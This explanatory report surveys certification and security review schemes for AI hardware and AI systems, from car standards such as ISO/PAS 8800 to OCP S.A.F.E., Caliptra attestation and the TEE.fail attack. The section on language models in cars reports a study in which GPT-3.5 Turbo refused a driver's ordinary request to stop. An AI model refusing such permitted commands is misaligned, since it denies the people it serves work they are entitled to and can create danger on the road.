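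The researchers then tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. The network receives voltage, current and temperature as 64-bit numbers scaled between 0 and 1. In each run, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 and compared the network's estimates with those from correct data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature.

A simple range check would catch some of these faults. For example, fixing the eleventh bit at 1 turns a scaled voltage of 0.4 into 1.6, which is above the maximum of 1. But fixing a bit at 0 in the same part of the number makes the value smaller, so it stays within the range. The size of the change in the input was a poor guide to its effect on the estimates. When bits were fixed at 0, the temperature data changed the most, but this affected the estimates the least.

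The experiment covers only a small part of what an assessor would need. The researchers left testing the monitor for future work, although the whole design depends on it. If the monitor and the network share a voltage sensor, a fault in that sensor could give both a wrong reading at once, and voltage faults cause the largest errors. The network's data came from six discharge cycles, but the overcharging hazard arises during charging. The researchers expect similar results there. They also changed only the inputs, so the study doesn't show what happens when a fault in the chip alters the network's weights or arithmetic.

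### An AI safety certificate for an encryption block

In March 2026 the testing company SGS-TÜV Saar certified a product from Synopsys, which licenses chip designs to other companies, under ISO/PAS 8800. SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026) calls it the first semiconductor product certified to the specification. Until then, according to SGS, companies had mostly applied ISO/PAS 8800 to complete AI systems or models.

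The product is a MACsec block, a circuit design that chip makers build into their own chips to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate data on a car's Ethernet network. It runs no neural network and has no training data, so much of ISO/PAS 8800 does not apply to it. Under the division that Skoglund and colleagues describe, the block is a part without AI and belongs under ISO 26262. Synopsys says it is also certified to that standard.

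There is a reasonable argument for including it, since even a good model will make bad decisions if camera images arrive late or altered. Suriyanarayanan (2026) of Synopsys writes in *World First* that the certification shows that the block protects the data while keeping the predictable timing that AI in cars needs. At most, the certificate is evidence about the data's path to the AI. It is not evidence that any accelerator calculates correctly or that any model recognises pedestrians.

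Neither company's announcement explains which requirements SGS-TÜV Saar considered relevant or what it tested. Synopsys supplies the assessment report and an "AI safety analysis" with the block, and a chip maker should read both before relying on the certificate.

Some circuits that do run neural networks are certified under the older standard. VeriSilicon (2025) announced that SGS-TÜV Saar had certified one of its neural processor designs to ISO 26262 at ASIL B. Wood (2024) reports a similar certification for a neural processor from Expedera. A buyer who compares only the names of the standards could mistake the encryption block for the AI product.

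### Infineon's accelerator and later certificates

Infineon's AURIX TC4x microcontrollers for cars contain an AI accelerator called the PPU. Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems assessed the microcontrollers under its own SAFE AI framework, which draws on ISO/PAS 8800 and evaluates the trustworthiness of AI in terms of robustness, data, operating conditions and environment.

Infineon's *AURIX™ TC4x microcontrollers for embedded AI application development receive safety assessment* reports that the family passed a research institute's assessment against the institute's own criteria. Infineon does not present this as a certificate to ISO/PAS 8800, but says the chips have mechanisms that help carmakers comply "at the application level". A carmaker that runs a neural network on the chip still has to show that the network is safe.

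In the same announcement, Infineon calls the accelerator "ASIL-D compliant" without attributing the claim to Fraunhofer or a certification body. Buyers could mistake this for a certification, because SGS offers chip makers certification marks such as "ASIL X compliant", where X is the level. To check the claim, a carmaker would need the safety manual and the failure-rate calculation behind it, including the assumptions about temporary faults.

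Later ISO/PAS 8800 certificates have gone to carmakers for their processes. In August 2026 the Chinese carmaker Chery received one for developing and managing AI systems in cars, according to CHIP Online's *Otomobiller akıllandıkça riskler değişiyor* (2026). In the same month TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first, for the management processes of a research centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. Suriyanarayanan writes that ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on "verified product behavior, not just development processes". As the Dongfeng certificate shows, buyers need to check whether a particular certificate covers product behavior or processes.

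### Who sets the targets

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers from BMW and the safety company exida with academic colleagues, criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. The paper argues that existing standards do not explain how to do this for cars in which the driver may look away from the road. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about the method.

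As a specification for components, ISO/PAS 8800 arguably has to take its targets from elsewhere. Werling and colleagues build on it and add the missing step for BMW's system for motorway traffic jams. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate that the combination fails about 11 times in a million, and calculate that supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take around 100,000 successful stops.

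The estimate assumes that the sensors fail independently, which the authors acknowledge and examine later in their framework. If the neural networks for all three sensors run on one accelerator, a single fault could disable them together, so the vehicle-level calculation needs the accelerator's failure rate as well as the accuracy of each network.

### Language models in cars

Some researchers and carmakers want large language models to help control cars, for example by turning a spoken request into a manoeuvre. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover find that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means that an AI system acts in line with human values and intentions. The specification's data requirements are also hard to meet with a bought-in language model, because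 the carmaker had no control over its training.

The researchers gave 30 spoken commands to an open-source driving system with each of four language models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, while the other three chose to stop. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds.

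The test is small and newer models may do better, but its purpose was to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests remedies, including adversarial testing and written instructions that specify the model's values, but Feakins and colleagues consider such instructions untested in safety-critical uses. A safety cage like the battery monitor is another option, though they think it is unclear how one would work for a language model.

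## Certificates for the AI function: TÜV AUSTRIA, CertX and product inspection

Carmakers have a chain of standards that lets them trace a safety requirement from a hazard on the road down to a chip's failure rate. Makers of most other AI products don't, so several testing companies offer schemes that start from the AI function, meaning what the trained model does with its inputs.

### TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI catalogue

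The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has worked since 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz on a catalogue of audit requirements called Trusted AI. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) sets out the scientific basis of its second edition. The catalogue has three pillars: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The software pillar covers only the basics, and systems with significant security risks need a separate certificate to an established security standard. The functional requirements are the core of the catalogue, with 13 sections that cover an AI system from task definition through data collection and testing to operation and user documentation.

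According to TÜV AUSTRIA's web page *Solution*, auditors study the documents, interview the developers, and then inspect the model and its protection against manipulation. TÜV AUSTRIA repeats the audit in a shorter form every year and requires recertification after three years. So far it certifies only models trained by supervised learning.

The functional requirements build on an argument in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023). Nobody can predict from the training process how a large neural network will behave on new inputs, so developers have to test it on random samples, much as drug companies test a medicine in a trial. That requires defining the cases the system will handle, setting a minimum performance, and running a statistical test on independent data.

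The domain definition must describe the intended use, the technical conditions for the inputs, and a procedure for drawing random samples. Schweighofer and colleagues use the example of a system that looks for paint scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and the rest red. If the auditors draw parts at random, the system can score 80% even if it misjudges every red part. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, a system that is perfect on blue parts needs 60% on red ones to reach the same score. An accuracy figure therefore means little to a buyer who doesn't know how the developers chose the test cases.

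The company must also set the minimum performance before it measures the model, based on the risks of the application. Otherwise it could choose a threshold that it already knows the model meets.

### How many test cases an error bound needs

A model can exceed the minimum accuracy by chance, so its measured accuracy has to be above the minimum by a margin that depends on the number of test cases. In the white paper's example, the minimum is 90% and the model gets 94% of the cases right. With 100 test cases the model fails, because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least as well about 12% of the time, and the usual limit is 5%. With 200 cases that probability falls to about 3%, so the model passes.

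Stricter requirements need far more test cases. Suppose the error rate must be below *e* and the model makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases. A model with an error rate of exactly *e* would also make no mistakes with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The test shows that the requirement is met at the 5% significance level if this probability is at most 5%, which requires roughly 3/*e* cases.

| Error rate to rule out | Test cases needed, all answered correctly |
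|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These are minimum figures, and a company that tests only that many cases will often fail with a good model. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has a 22% chance of handling 299 cases without a mistake. If the company tests 2,000 cases instead, it can allow up to 12 mistakes at the same 5% level, and the same model passes about 79% of the time.

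Schweighofer and colleagues also want a correction when a company tests several requirements on the same data, since every extra test is another chance of a false pass. The correction is stricter than necessary if the model must pass every test to be certified, because a model that falls short on one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The correction matters when one pass among many attempts is enough. For example, a company that retrains an inadequate model ten times and tests each version at the 5% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false pass.

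The white paper proposes two ways to handle models that change after certification. In fixed-sequence testing, each new version is tested against the full 5% limit, but after the first failure no later version can pass. In the fallback procedure, the company divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance. If a version passes, its share carries over to the next. If it fails, its share is lost, but testing can continue.

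### Keeping the test data independent

This arithmetic assumes that the developers have not used the test cases, even indirectly. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had split 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random, so images of the same patient were in both the training data and the data used to check the model. The model could recognise patients instead of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, its performance dropped.

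TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors report similar mistakes, such as frames from the same video in both sets. They have also found developers who simulated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real images of them.

Nessler and colleagues reject a fixed official test set for certification, arguing that once companies have a commercial reason to pass it, information about it will leak into training. They want testers to draw fresh samples after training has finished. This is expensive because each sample needs a correct answer for comparison, which in medicine may require a specialist or a laboratory experiment.

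### How far the catalogue reaches towards the chip

None of the 13 functional sections is about the processor. The domain definition covers properties of the input hardware, such as the camera's resolution and settings. The robustness requirements cover unfamiliar inputs and inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead the model. Schweighofer and colleagues plan to cover poisoned training data, privacy attacks and misuse as well, but don't mention flipped bits in the stored weights.

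The statistical test might still reveal a hardware problem if the auditors ran it on the finished device. An arithmetic circuit that is wrong in every calculation would lower the measured accuracy. But a fault that spoils one answer in 100,000 would appear in a 299-case test only about 0.3% of the time. The results also hold only for the exact weights tested, not for a version compressed later.

The certificate has limited official standing. Schweighofer and colleagues state that their approach is not part of an accredited scheme or of the third-party assessment under the AI Act, though they expect it to meet the future standards. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it will, because the catalogue is not public, according to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025). The company also sells preparation for certification under its own scheme, which gives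 it an interest in customers passing.

### The Swiss scheme from Zurich and CertX

The Zurich University of Applied Sciences and CertX, a certification company in Fribourg, based their scheme on an analysis of 38 laws, standards and guidelines rather than on one statistical test. They turned these documents into objectives, each with suggested ways of showing compliance. *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues) describes the early version, which concentrated on reliability and transparency.

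They demonstrate it on a neural network that classifies images of skin lesions. To test reliability, the scheme suggests adding noise to test images or changing their brightness, and measuring how much accuracy drops. An assessor can also check calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches its success rate. A common measure groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the network is 95% confident about 100 images and gets 85 right, and 60% confident about another 100 and gets 58 right. The gaps are 10 and 2 percentage points, so the calibration error is 6 points. For a doctor, the 10-point gap is more worrying because it affects the diagnoses the network is most confident about.

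The skin-lesion network only illustrates a few objectives. The researchers also tried their methods on products from industrial partners, but the partners asked to remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot see how a real product fared.

In a later paper, Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, give the number of objectives for each topic:

| Topic | Objectives | Ways of showing compliance |
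|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Security | 5 | 17 |
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |

The applicant first classifies the system's risk under the AI Act, and the certifier checks the classification. The applicant also defines the expected performance and the performance metrics, and must justify its choice of metrics. A hardware fault could come up under reliability, safety or security, but safety and security have only seven objectives between them. The automated tests can run on any workstation, which lets a company keep its data in-house, but workstation results are not evidence about the chip in the product.

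### The British Standards Institution's three assessments

As Biometric Update describes them, the three assessments the British Standards Institution announced in October 2026 differ in what they examine and what the customer receives.

| Assessment | What the assessors examine | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model and its data | During the pilot, preparation for the AI Act's assessment |
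| Applications of large language models | The finished application's answers | An evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
| AI risk management | How the developer controls the risks of one product, model or module | A certificate, a technical report and the institution's Mark of Trust |

The biometric service covers remote identification, emotion recognition, and some systems that sort people into categories. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock. The British Standards Institution received temporary accreditation for this work from the Dutch accreditation council in March 2026, but it has not yet been designated under the AI Act.

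The language-model assessment tests the application with the customer's own data, instructions and filters, so it can find problems that tests of the underlying model would miss. It therefore measures behaviour most directly, but the certificate and the mark come with the risk-management assessment, which examines how the developer deals with risks. A chatbot can carry the mark without anyone having measured its answers.

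The risk-management assessment is also the one most likely to involve hardware. It uses NIST's framework for AI risks and the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894, which lists hardware problems among the possible sources of risk. An assessor could therefore ask how a developer deals with faulty chips, and the developer might point to a backup or a monitoring procedure without testing any accelerators.

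### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. Auditors check whether the organisation has assessed its risks, assigned responsibilities and followed its own rules. They certify the organisation for the activities it has included in the system's scope.

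The auditors do not have to measure any product. According to a comparison by the British Standards Institution (2026), the standard sets process requirements for checking individual AI systems and lists controls from which the organisation selects. The AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have procedures for verifying that system. A separate European standard, EN 18286, is being prepared for this purpose.

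Suppose a certified company makes a camera that detects people in lift doorways. Its procedure requires an accuracy test before each release, and the auditor finds the test records in order. The company can still keep its certificate if the camera detects only 80% of people and a manager has approved this according to the rules. The certificate makes it more likely that the company ran the test and recorded the result, but a buyer who wants to know the camera's accuracy has to ask for the result.

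International guidance on certifying AI systems themselves is still a draft. The German standards body DIN lists the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), as open for comment until 3 November 2026. It covers how to design assessment schemes, so it could make future schemes easier to compare.

### Industrial machines and robots

For machines in factories, the starting point is IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, from which the car industry derived ISO 26262. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 1,000 FIT, and SIL 3 less than a tenth of that. The standard also sets requirements for chips, and the maker has to account for random faults in any processor that performs the safety function. A safety assessment under IEC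 61508 therefore covers lower levels of the system than the catalogues above do.

Neural networks fit badly into this framework. For example, a robot arm might rely on one to stop when a camera detects a person nearby. If the network analyses ten images per second and gets 99% right, it makes 360 errors an hour. Most are harmless because the network usually gets the next image right, but glare or an unusual posture can mislead it for many images in a row. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the function meets SIL 2.

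ISO and IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in 2024 to connect AI and functional safety. It distinguishes between AI that performs the safety function itself, AI that helps engineers develop it, AI that influences it indirectly, and AI that is separated well enough that it cannot affect it. It also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology under existing standards such as IEC 61508. For class II, the existing standards are not sufficient, but known additional methods, such as further testing, can reduce the risk enough. For class III, no such methods are known.

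If the robot's network is the only thing that stops the arm, it performs the safety function, and its maker has to argue that it belongs in class II and supply the additional evidence. If a light curtain without AI always stops the arm when someone reaches in, and the network only slows the arm earlier, the maker can put the safety requirements on the light curtain. Like the safety cage around the battery network, this design has a weakness if the light curtain and the network depend on a shared component.

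A technical report contains no requirements, so a company cannot, strictly speaking, be certified as conforming to TR 5469. ISO and IEC are developing the TS 22440 series to provide requirements, with other parts for guidance and examples. Safety companies that work with robot makers still refer to the series as upcoming. Until it is published, certifiers have to combine IEC 61508 with their own judgement of the network, as carmakers did before ISO/PAS 8800.

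### NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab

In January 2025 the chip maker NVIDIA opened an inspection lab for AI in vehicles. According to Gasgoo's *From the Lab to the Road*, the lab covered standards including ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and the car industry's cybersecurity standard. The lab is now part of Halos, NVIDIA's package of safety hardware and software for cars and robots. The US-based ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. ANAB has since extended the accreditation to standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural machines.

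The lab inspects products that other companies build to work with NVIDIA's technology. A sensor maker, for example, receives a report and a certificate that its component meets the safety and security requirements for use with NVIDIA's hardware and software, according to NVIDIA. A car or robot maker can use these documents as supporting evidence when it seeks certification or official approval for the finished machine. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) likewise describes the inspection as a foundation for later certification. The sensor maker's certificate does not cover the NVIDIA processor.

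Membership in the lab is even weaker evidence. SecEdge (2026), which sells security software for devices, announced that its product was "onboarding" into the lab. Onboarding is the start of the process, so a buyer should wait for the inspection report.

The lab's independence is open to question because NVIDIA wrote the platform's rules, sells the chips and gains customers whenever another company's component passes. If a sensor and an NVIDIA processor fail together, the inspectors may have to decide whether the fault lies with their own employer. But NVIDIA's engineers know the platform better than any outside laboratory, and faults between components are hard to find without that knowledge.

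Accreditation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 recognises three types of inspection body. Type A is fully independent of the companies that design, make or sell the inspected items. Type B inspects only for its parent organisation. Type C also has a parent organisation but inspects for others too, and must keep inspection sufficiently separate from its other work. An accredited lab can therefore belong to a manufacturer, so buyers should ask which type ANAB assigned to the lab and which items that covers.

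GGBA, the investment agency for western Switzerland, reports that the lab helps companies prepare for third-party certification under IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, a standard for the control systems of machines. CertX and SGS, which carry out such certification, recognise the lab. How much certification protects a buyer depends on whether the certifiers repeat the critical tests or accept NVIDIA's reports. If they accept the reports, a robot's independent certificate could rest partly on tests by the company that sold its processor.

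## OCP S.A.F.E. and Caliptra: security review of data-centre chips

Cloud companies use processors, accelerators, network cards and drives from many suppliers in their data centres, and most of these devices run firmware that the supplier can update. A flaw in the firmware can expose every customer on a machine, so many cloud companies hired outside experts to audit it. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, describes two drawbacks of these audits. Each device maker had to meet overlapping demands from several cloud companies, and the results of an audit usually stayed with the company that had ordered it.

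In October 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project introduced the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.), under which a device maker commissions one security review that all its customers can use. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, another aim is to reduce competitive objections to sharing source code. A chip maker may not want to show its code to Google or Microsoft, which design chips of their own, but it can show the code to an independent reviewer in confidence.

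### How a review works

The Open Compute Project decides which companies may act as reviewers. Applicants submit an assessment against the programme's criteria, sign an agreement and pay a fee. Under the EUCC, by contrast, a national accreditation body must confirm a laboratory's competence. Some reviewers helped write the requirements that every reviewer must meet. They include the security company IOActive, one of three founding reviewers, according to its *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*.

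A review starts with a threat model, which describes the attacks the device should withstand. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the procedure at the review company NCC Group. The reviewer checks the maker's threat model, or writes one if the maker has none. The maker hands over design documents, circuit diagrams and source code, and makes its engineers available for questions. The reviewer then works through one or more of three scopes, each building on the one before. The table combines descriptions of the scopes by IOActive and by another reviewer, Tetrel, in its *Open Compute Project*.

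| Scope | Where the attack comes from | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside the chip, for example through external flash memory, debug ports or the PCI Express link | Source code of the firmware, including the permanent boot code |
| 2 | Also from one part of the device against another, for example against its security processor | Also the hardware code that describes the circuits |
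| 3 | Also physical attacks, such as fault injection and side-channel attacks | Also the physical chip |

At Scope 2, for example, Kondziela and colleagues found an unclear boundary between a device's main system and a new protected environment, which would have let an attacker in one exploit the other. At Scope 3, they quickly showed that fault injection could plausibly bypass the firmware checks of a device's main chip at start-up.

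A maker can choose different scopes for different parts of a chip. IOActive gives the example of a processor with Scope 3 for its root of trust and Scope 2 for its application cores. A buyer who sees "Scope 3" in an advertisement therefore has to find out which part it covers. The published scope document should also show whether the reviewer examined the circuits. In a brochure, IOActive (2026) describes circuit examination as the ideal at Scope 3, while its web page lists it as a normal part of Scopes 2 and 3.

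### The short-form report

The reviewer first gives the maker a detailed confidential report. The maker fixes the problems, and the reviewer tests the fixes. If the maker asks, the reviewer then writes a short-form report for the public. This is a signed file that software can read, containing the maker's name, the device, a hash of the firmware and a score for each finding. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the firmware, and any change to the firmware produces a different one.

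The scores use two scales that run in opposite directions. Software findings have a CVSS score from 0 to 10, where a higher number means a more serious flaw. Hardware findings at Scope 3 have a JIL score, which comes from the smart-card industry and, like ENISA's points, measures the effort an attacker needs, so a higher score is better for the buyer.

Publishing the report earns the device the status "OCP S.A.F.E. Approved" and a listing on the Open Compute Project's online marketplace. The word "approved" is misleading, because Kondziela and colleagues stress that nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review. They advise makers to publish even reports with open findings, so that the makers control how the public hears about them. Makers can also decide not to publish, so buyers cannot tell whether a device without a published report did badly in a review or never had one. The reviewer can refuse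 to write the short-form report if the maker supplied too little information.

An approval applies to one combination of product and firmware. If a reviewer examined version 4.1 of an accelerator's firmware and the maker releases version 4.2, the new firmware's hash does not match the reviewed one, and the maker needs another review to claim approval for the new version. The reviewer can limit the new review to the changes and their side effects. IOActive, which sells these reviews, forecasts that follow-ups will take 75–90% less code-reading than the first review. From 1 January 2027 the programme will also require reviewers to use AI alongside human experts.

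### Minimum requirements and approved products

Since a review has no pass mark, the Open Compute Project published a separate list of minimum requirements, S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes the review service of the test company Keysight, summarises the list. Production firmware must carry signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and the device must prevent a return to older firmware versions. Accelerators also need hardware encryption for system memory and a root of trust that resists fault injection and side-channel attacks. None of the categories in the article covers whether the compute cores calculate correctly.

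Makers declare their own compliance with S.O.L.I.D., and according to Tetrel, the reviewer checks the declaration during a S.A.F.E. review. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway and why. Buyers should read this explanation, because it may depend on protections that not every operator's data centre has.

Bryankel reported in 2023 that AMD was one of the first companies to "prototype" publishing a short-form audit, which covered its Instinct MI300X line of AI accelerators. SK hynix published one for a solid-state drive at about the same time. In 2024 AMI completed reviews of its open-source start-up and management firmware for servers. Buyers of accelerators have to look up the exact product and firmware hash, because an audit from 2023 does not cover firmware released since.

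Some makers now have little choice but to undergo a S.A.F.E. review. Microsoft signs the firmware that servers and PCs run at start-up, and machines with secure boot normally reject unsigned firmware. Many add-in cards contain a small program of this kind, called an option ROM. According to IOActive, since 20 October 2025 Microsoft has required a S.A.F.E. audit at Scope 1 or above at least every 12 months before it signs such programs. An accelerator maker could meet this requirement for its option ROM without any review of the firmware that runs the compute cores.

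### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Buyers can rely on a review only if they can check that their own device runs the reviewed firmware. To make this check possible, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers build into their processors. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it as a block for data-centre chips such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. According to version 2.0 of the CHIPS Alliance specification (2025), the block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and starts in less than 200 milliseconds. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips.

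Each chip has its own device secret, which Caliptra derives from a random value stored in the chip's fuses. It uses a method called DICE to calculate further secrets from this one as the chip starts. In simplified form, the calculation is:

*next secret* = *f*(*current secret*, *hash of the next piece of firmware*)

Here *f* is a one-way function, so nobody can compute the current secret from the next one. The chip derives its signing keys from these secrets. If someone alters the firmware, the hash changes, so the chip calculates a different secret and its keys no longer match the certificates issued for the original firmware. An operator that buys a used chip can also add a new identity to the maker's, to avoid depending on the previous owner's certificates.

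Caliptra also records measurements of what the chip loads. Measuring firmware means calculating its hash before it runs and storing the result where later software cannot change it. Caliptra measures its own firmware, but the rest of the chip has to submit measurements of its code and settings, including whether a debug port is open. If an accelerator's designers forgot to submit a measurement of one control processor's firmware, Caliptra would sign an incomplete list of measurements without detecting the omission.

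The chip maker therefore has to integrate Caliptra correctly, and can use the Caliptra name only for products that pass an audit by an approved reviewer. Tetrel and IOActive both offer such audits. NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra itself, and its reviewers checked, among other things, whether an attacker could make the chip omit a measurement and whether signing leaked information about the device secret. That audit predates version 2.0 of the specification, which came out in July 2025 and added functions for updating and recovering a chip's firmware.

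### The approval of PUFrt

The Caliptra specification's threat model includes fault injection and the analysis of power use, but the specification strongly recommends countermeasures rather than requiring them. The threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package. The chip maker is responsible for the physical design and for circuits supplied by the chip factory.

PUFrt, the block that went through a Scope 3 review in 2026, fills part of this gap. It generates the device secret from tiny random differences between chips, stores data permanently in one-time programmable memory, and supplies random numbers. PUFsecurity says that ASPEED, which makes management chips for servers, has built the block into its Caliptra products, and that several memory manufacturers use it in their security systems.

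The company calls the result an approval for resistance to physical attack. Under the programme's rules, it means that a reviewer examined the block at Scope 3 and that PUFsecurity published the report. A chip designer would learn more from the JIL scores in that report, if it has any findings, than from the approval. Even a clean report would apply only to the block as the reviewer examined it. In an accelerator, PUFrt would have different circuits around it and a different power supply, and both can affect how much a side-channel attack reveals.

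### One attestation from chip to verifier

Suppose an AI company rents an accelerator and wants to send its model's weights to the chip only if the chip is genuine and runs reviewed firmware. To check this, the company uses a verifier, a program on a computer it trusts. The exchange has seven steps.

1. At start-up, the accelerator measures its firmware and settings, and its root of trust stores the results.
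2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
3. The root of trust signs the measurements and the nonce with a private key that only this chip holds.
4. The verifier follows the chip's certificates back to the manufacturer and checks that none has been revoked.
5. It checks the signature and the nonce.
6. It compares the measurements with reference values that the manufacturer has published for that firmware.
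7. It applies the company's own rules, such as "no open debug port" and "firmware with a published S.A.F.E. report". If everything matches, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, outlines a similar sequence for the company's Hopper GPUs. The user asked what the driver measurement covers. A matching hash does not show which files went into it. Manufacturers also choose which measurements to include in their reference files. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the reference file for its network devices contains only the measurements that affect security.

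NVIDIA runs a public service that supplies reference values for GPUs, network cards and switches. It can provide them in CoRIM, a format being developed by the internet standards body IETF. The short-form report of a S.A.F.E. review is also a CoRIM file, so a verifier can look up the measured hash in both automatically. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026) was still a draft in June 2026, so the format could change.

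A successful attestation shows that the chip runs the firmware the manufacturer released. That firmware may still contain flaws, which is why the security review matters. The chip may also calculate wrongly. An accelerator with a worn-out arithmetic circuit would still pass attestation, because its firmware and settings are correct.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

Companies can encrypt their data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data before working on it. The cloud operator controls the software underneath the customer's program and could read the data at that point. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor runs the program in a trusted execution environment, which it isolates from all other software on the machine, and encrypts the environment's data in memory.

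For AI, the protection has to extend to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, all with their protected modes switched on. It lists the server, processors and GPUs separately, with a column for the evidence on each and who is responsible for it. The customer needs this evidence for the whole combination, because a protected GPU is of little use if the program feeding it from the host processor is exposed.

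According to *TEE.fail*, a research project on attacks against these environments, they are meant to protect the privacy and integrity of data and the correctness of computation. "Correctness" here means that nobody has tampered with the program or its data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that attestation adds a signed statement that the environment ran the code the customer wanted.

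### Physical access to the memory

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that an attack called TEE.fail can defeat the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA if the attacker has physical access to a server's memory. They had previously reported a similar weakness in older Intel servers. According to Schneier on Security, the attack is cheap and simple, but the attacker must also have taken control of the operating system. Because the attack requires physical access, hackers working only over the internet cannot carry it out, but the cloud operator or an employee with access to the machines can. Confidential computing is supposed to protect the customer from both.

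The researchers attacked the host processor's memory without needing to break into the GPU. Customers rely on the host's attestation as well as the GPU's. The researchers showed that AI work could run outside the protected environment while attestation still succeeded. A verifier following the seven steps above would have released the key.

AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because its technology does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise said that the research did not change its position that these attacks are out of scope.

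The reply is consistent with the companies' technical documents, but customers who read only that the cloud provider cannot see their data would not expect the exception. The exception also affects what a certificate or review can show. Reviewers start from the threat model, so if the maker has excluded physical access to memory, they can correctly find no fault with the protected environment. Every S.A.F.E. review compares the maker's threat model with a common list of threats, so the reviewer can point out the exclusion, but the maker doesn't have to change the design.

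A Scope 3 approval for the root of trust would not have helped either, because the weakness was in the protection of data outside it. A requirement to encrypt memory would also not have helped, because the affected servers already encrypted theirs.

Customers who want protection from the operator need evidence about the data centre as well as the chip, including who can open the servers and whether anyone checks them for added hardware. Without that evidence, a company that rents GPUs from a provider it knows little about can treat a valid attestation as protection against other customers and remote hackers, but not against the provider.

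## China's security specifications and evaluations for AI chips

China has security requirements written specifically for AI accelerators and a separate government evaluation that gives accelerators a level from I to III. The requirements describe what a secure accelerator should do and how to test it. The evaluation, whose Chinese name means "secure and reliable" and is often shortened to Anke, also covers the company behind the chip and whether it can keep supplying the chip.

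### A specification for data-centre accelerators

*数据中心人工智能加速芯片安全技术规范* (2025), a specification by the Cyber Security Association of China (中国网络空间安全协会), took effect on 28 May 2026 as T/CSAC 024-2025. It covers data-centre accelerators such as GPUs, NPUs and TPUs, but not the smaller processors in cameras and cars. It is a "group standard", China's term for a voluntary standard issued by an association. The association offers it as a reference for assessing or certifying such chips, but the specification does not appoint laboratories or create a certificate.

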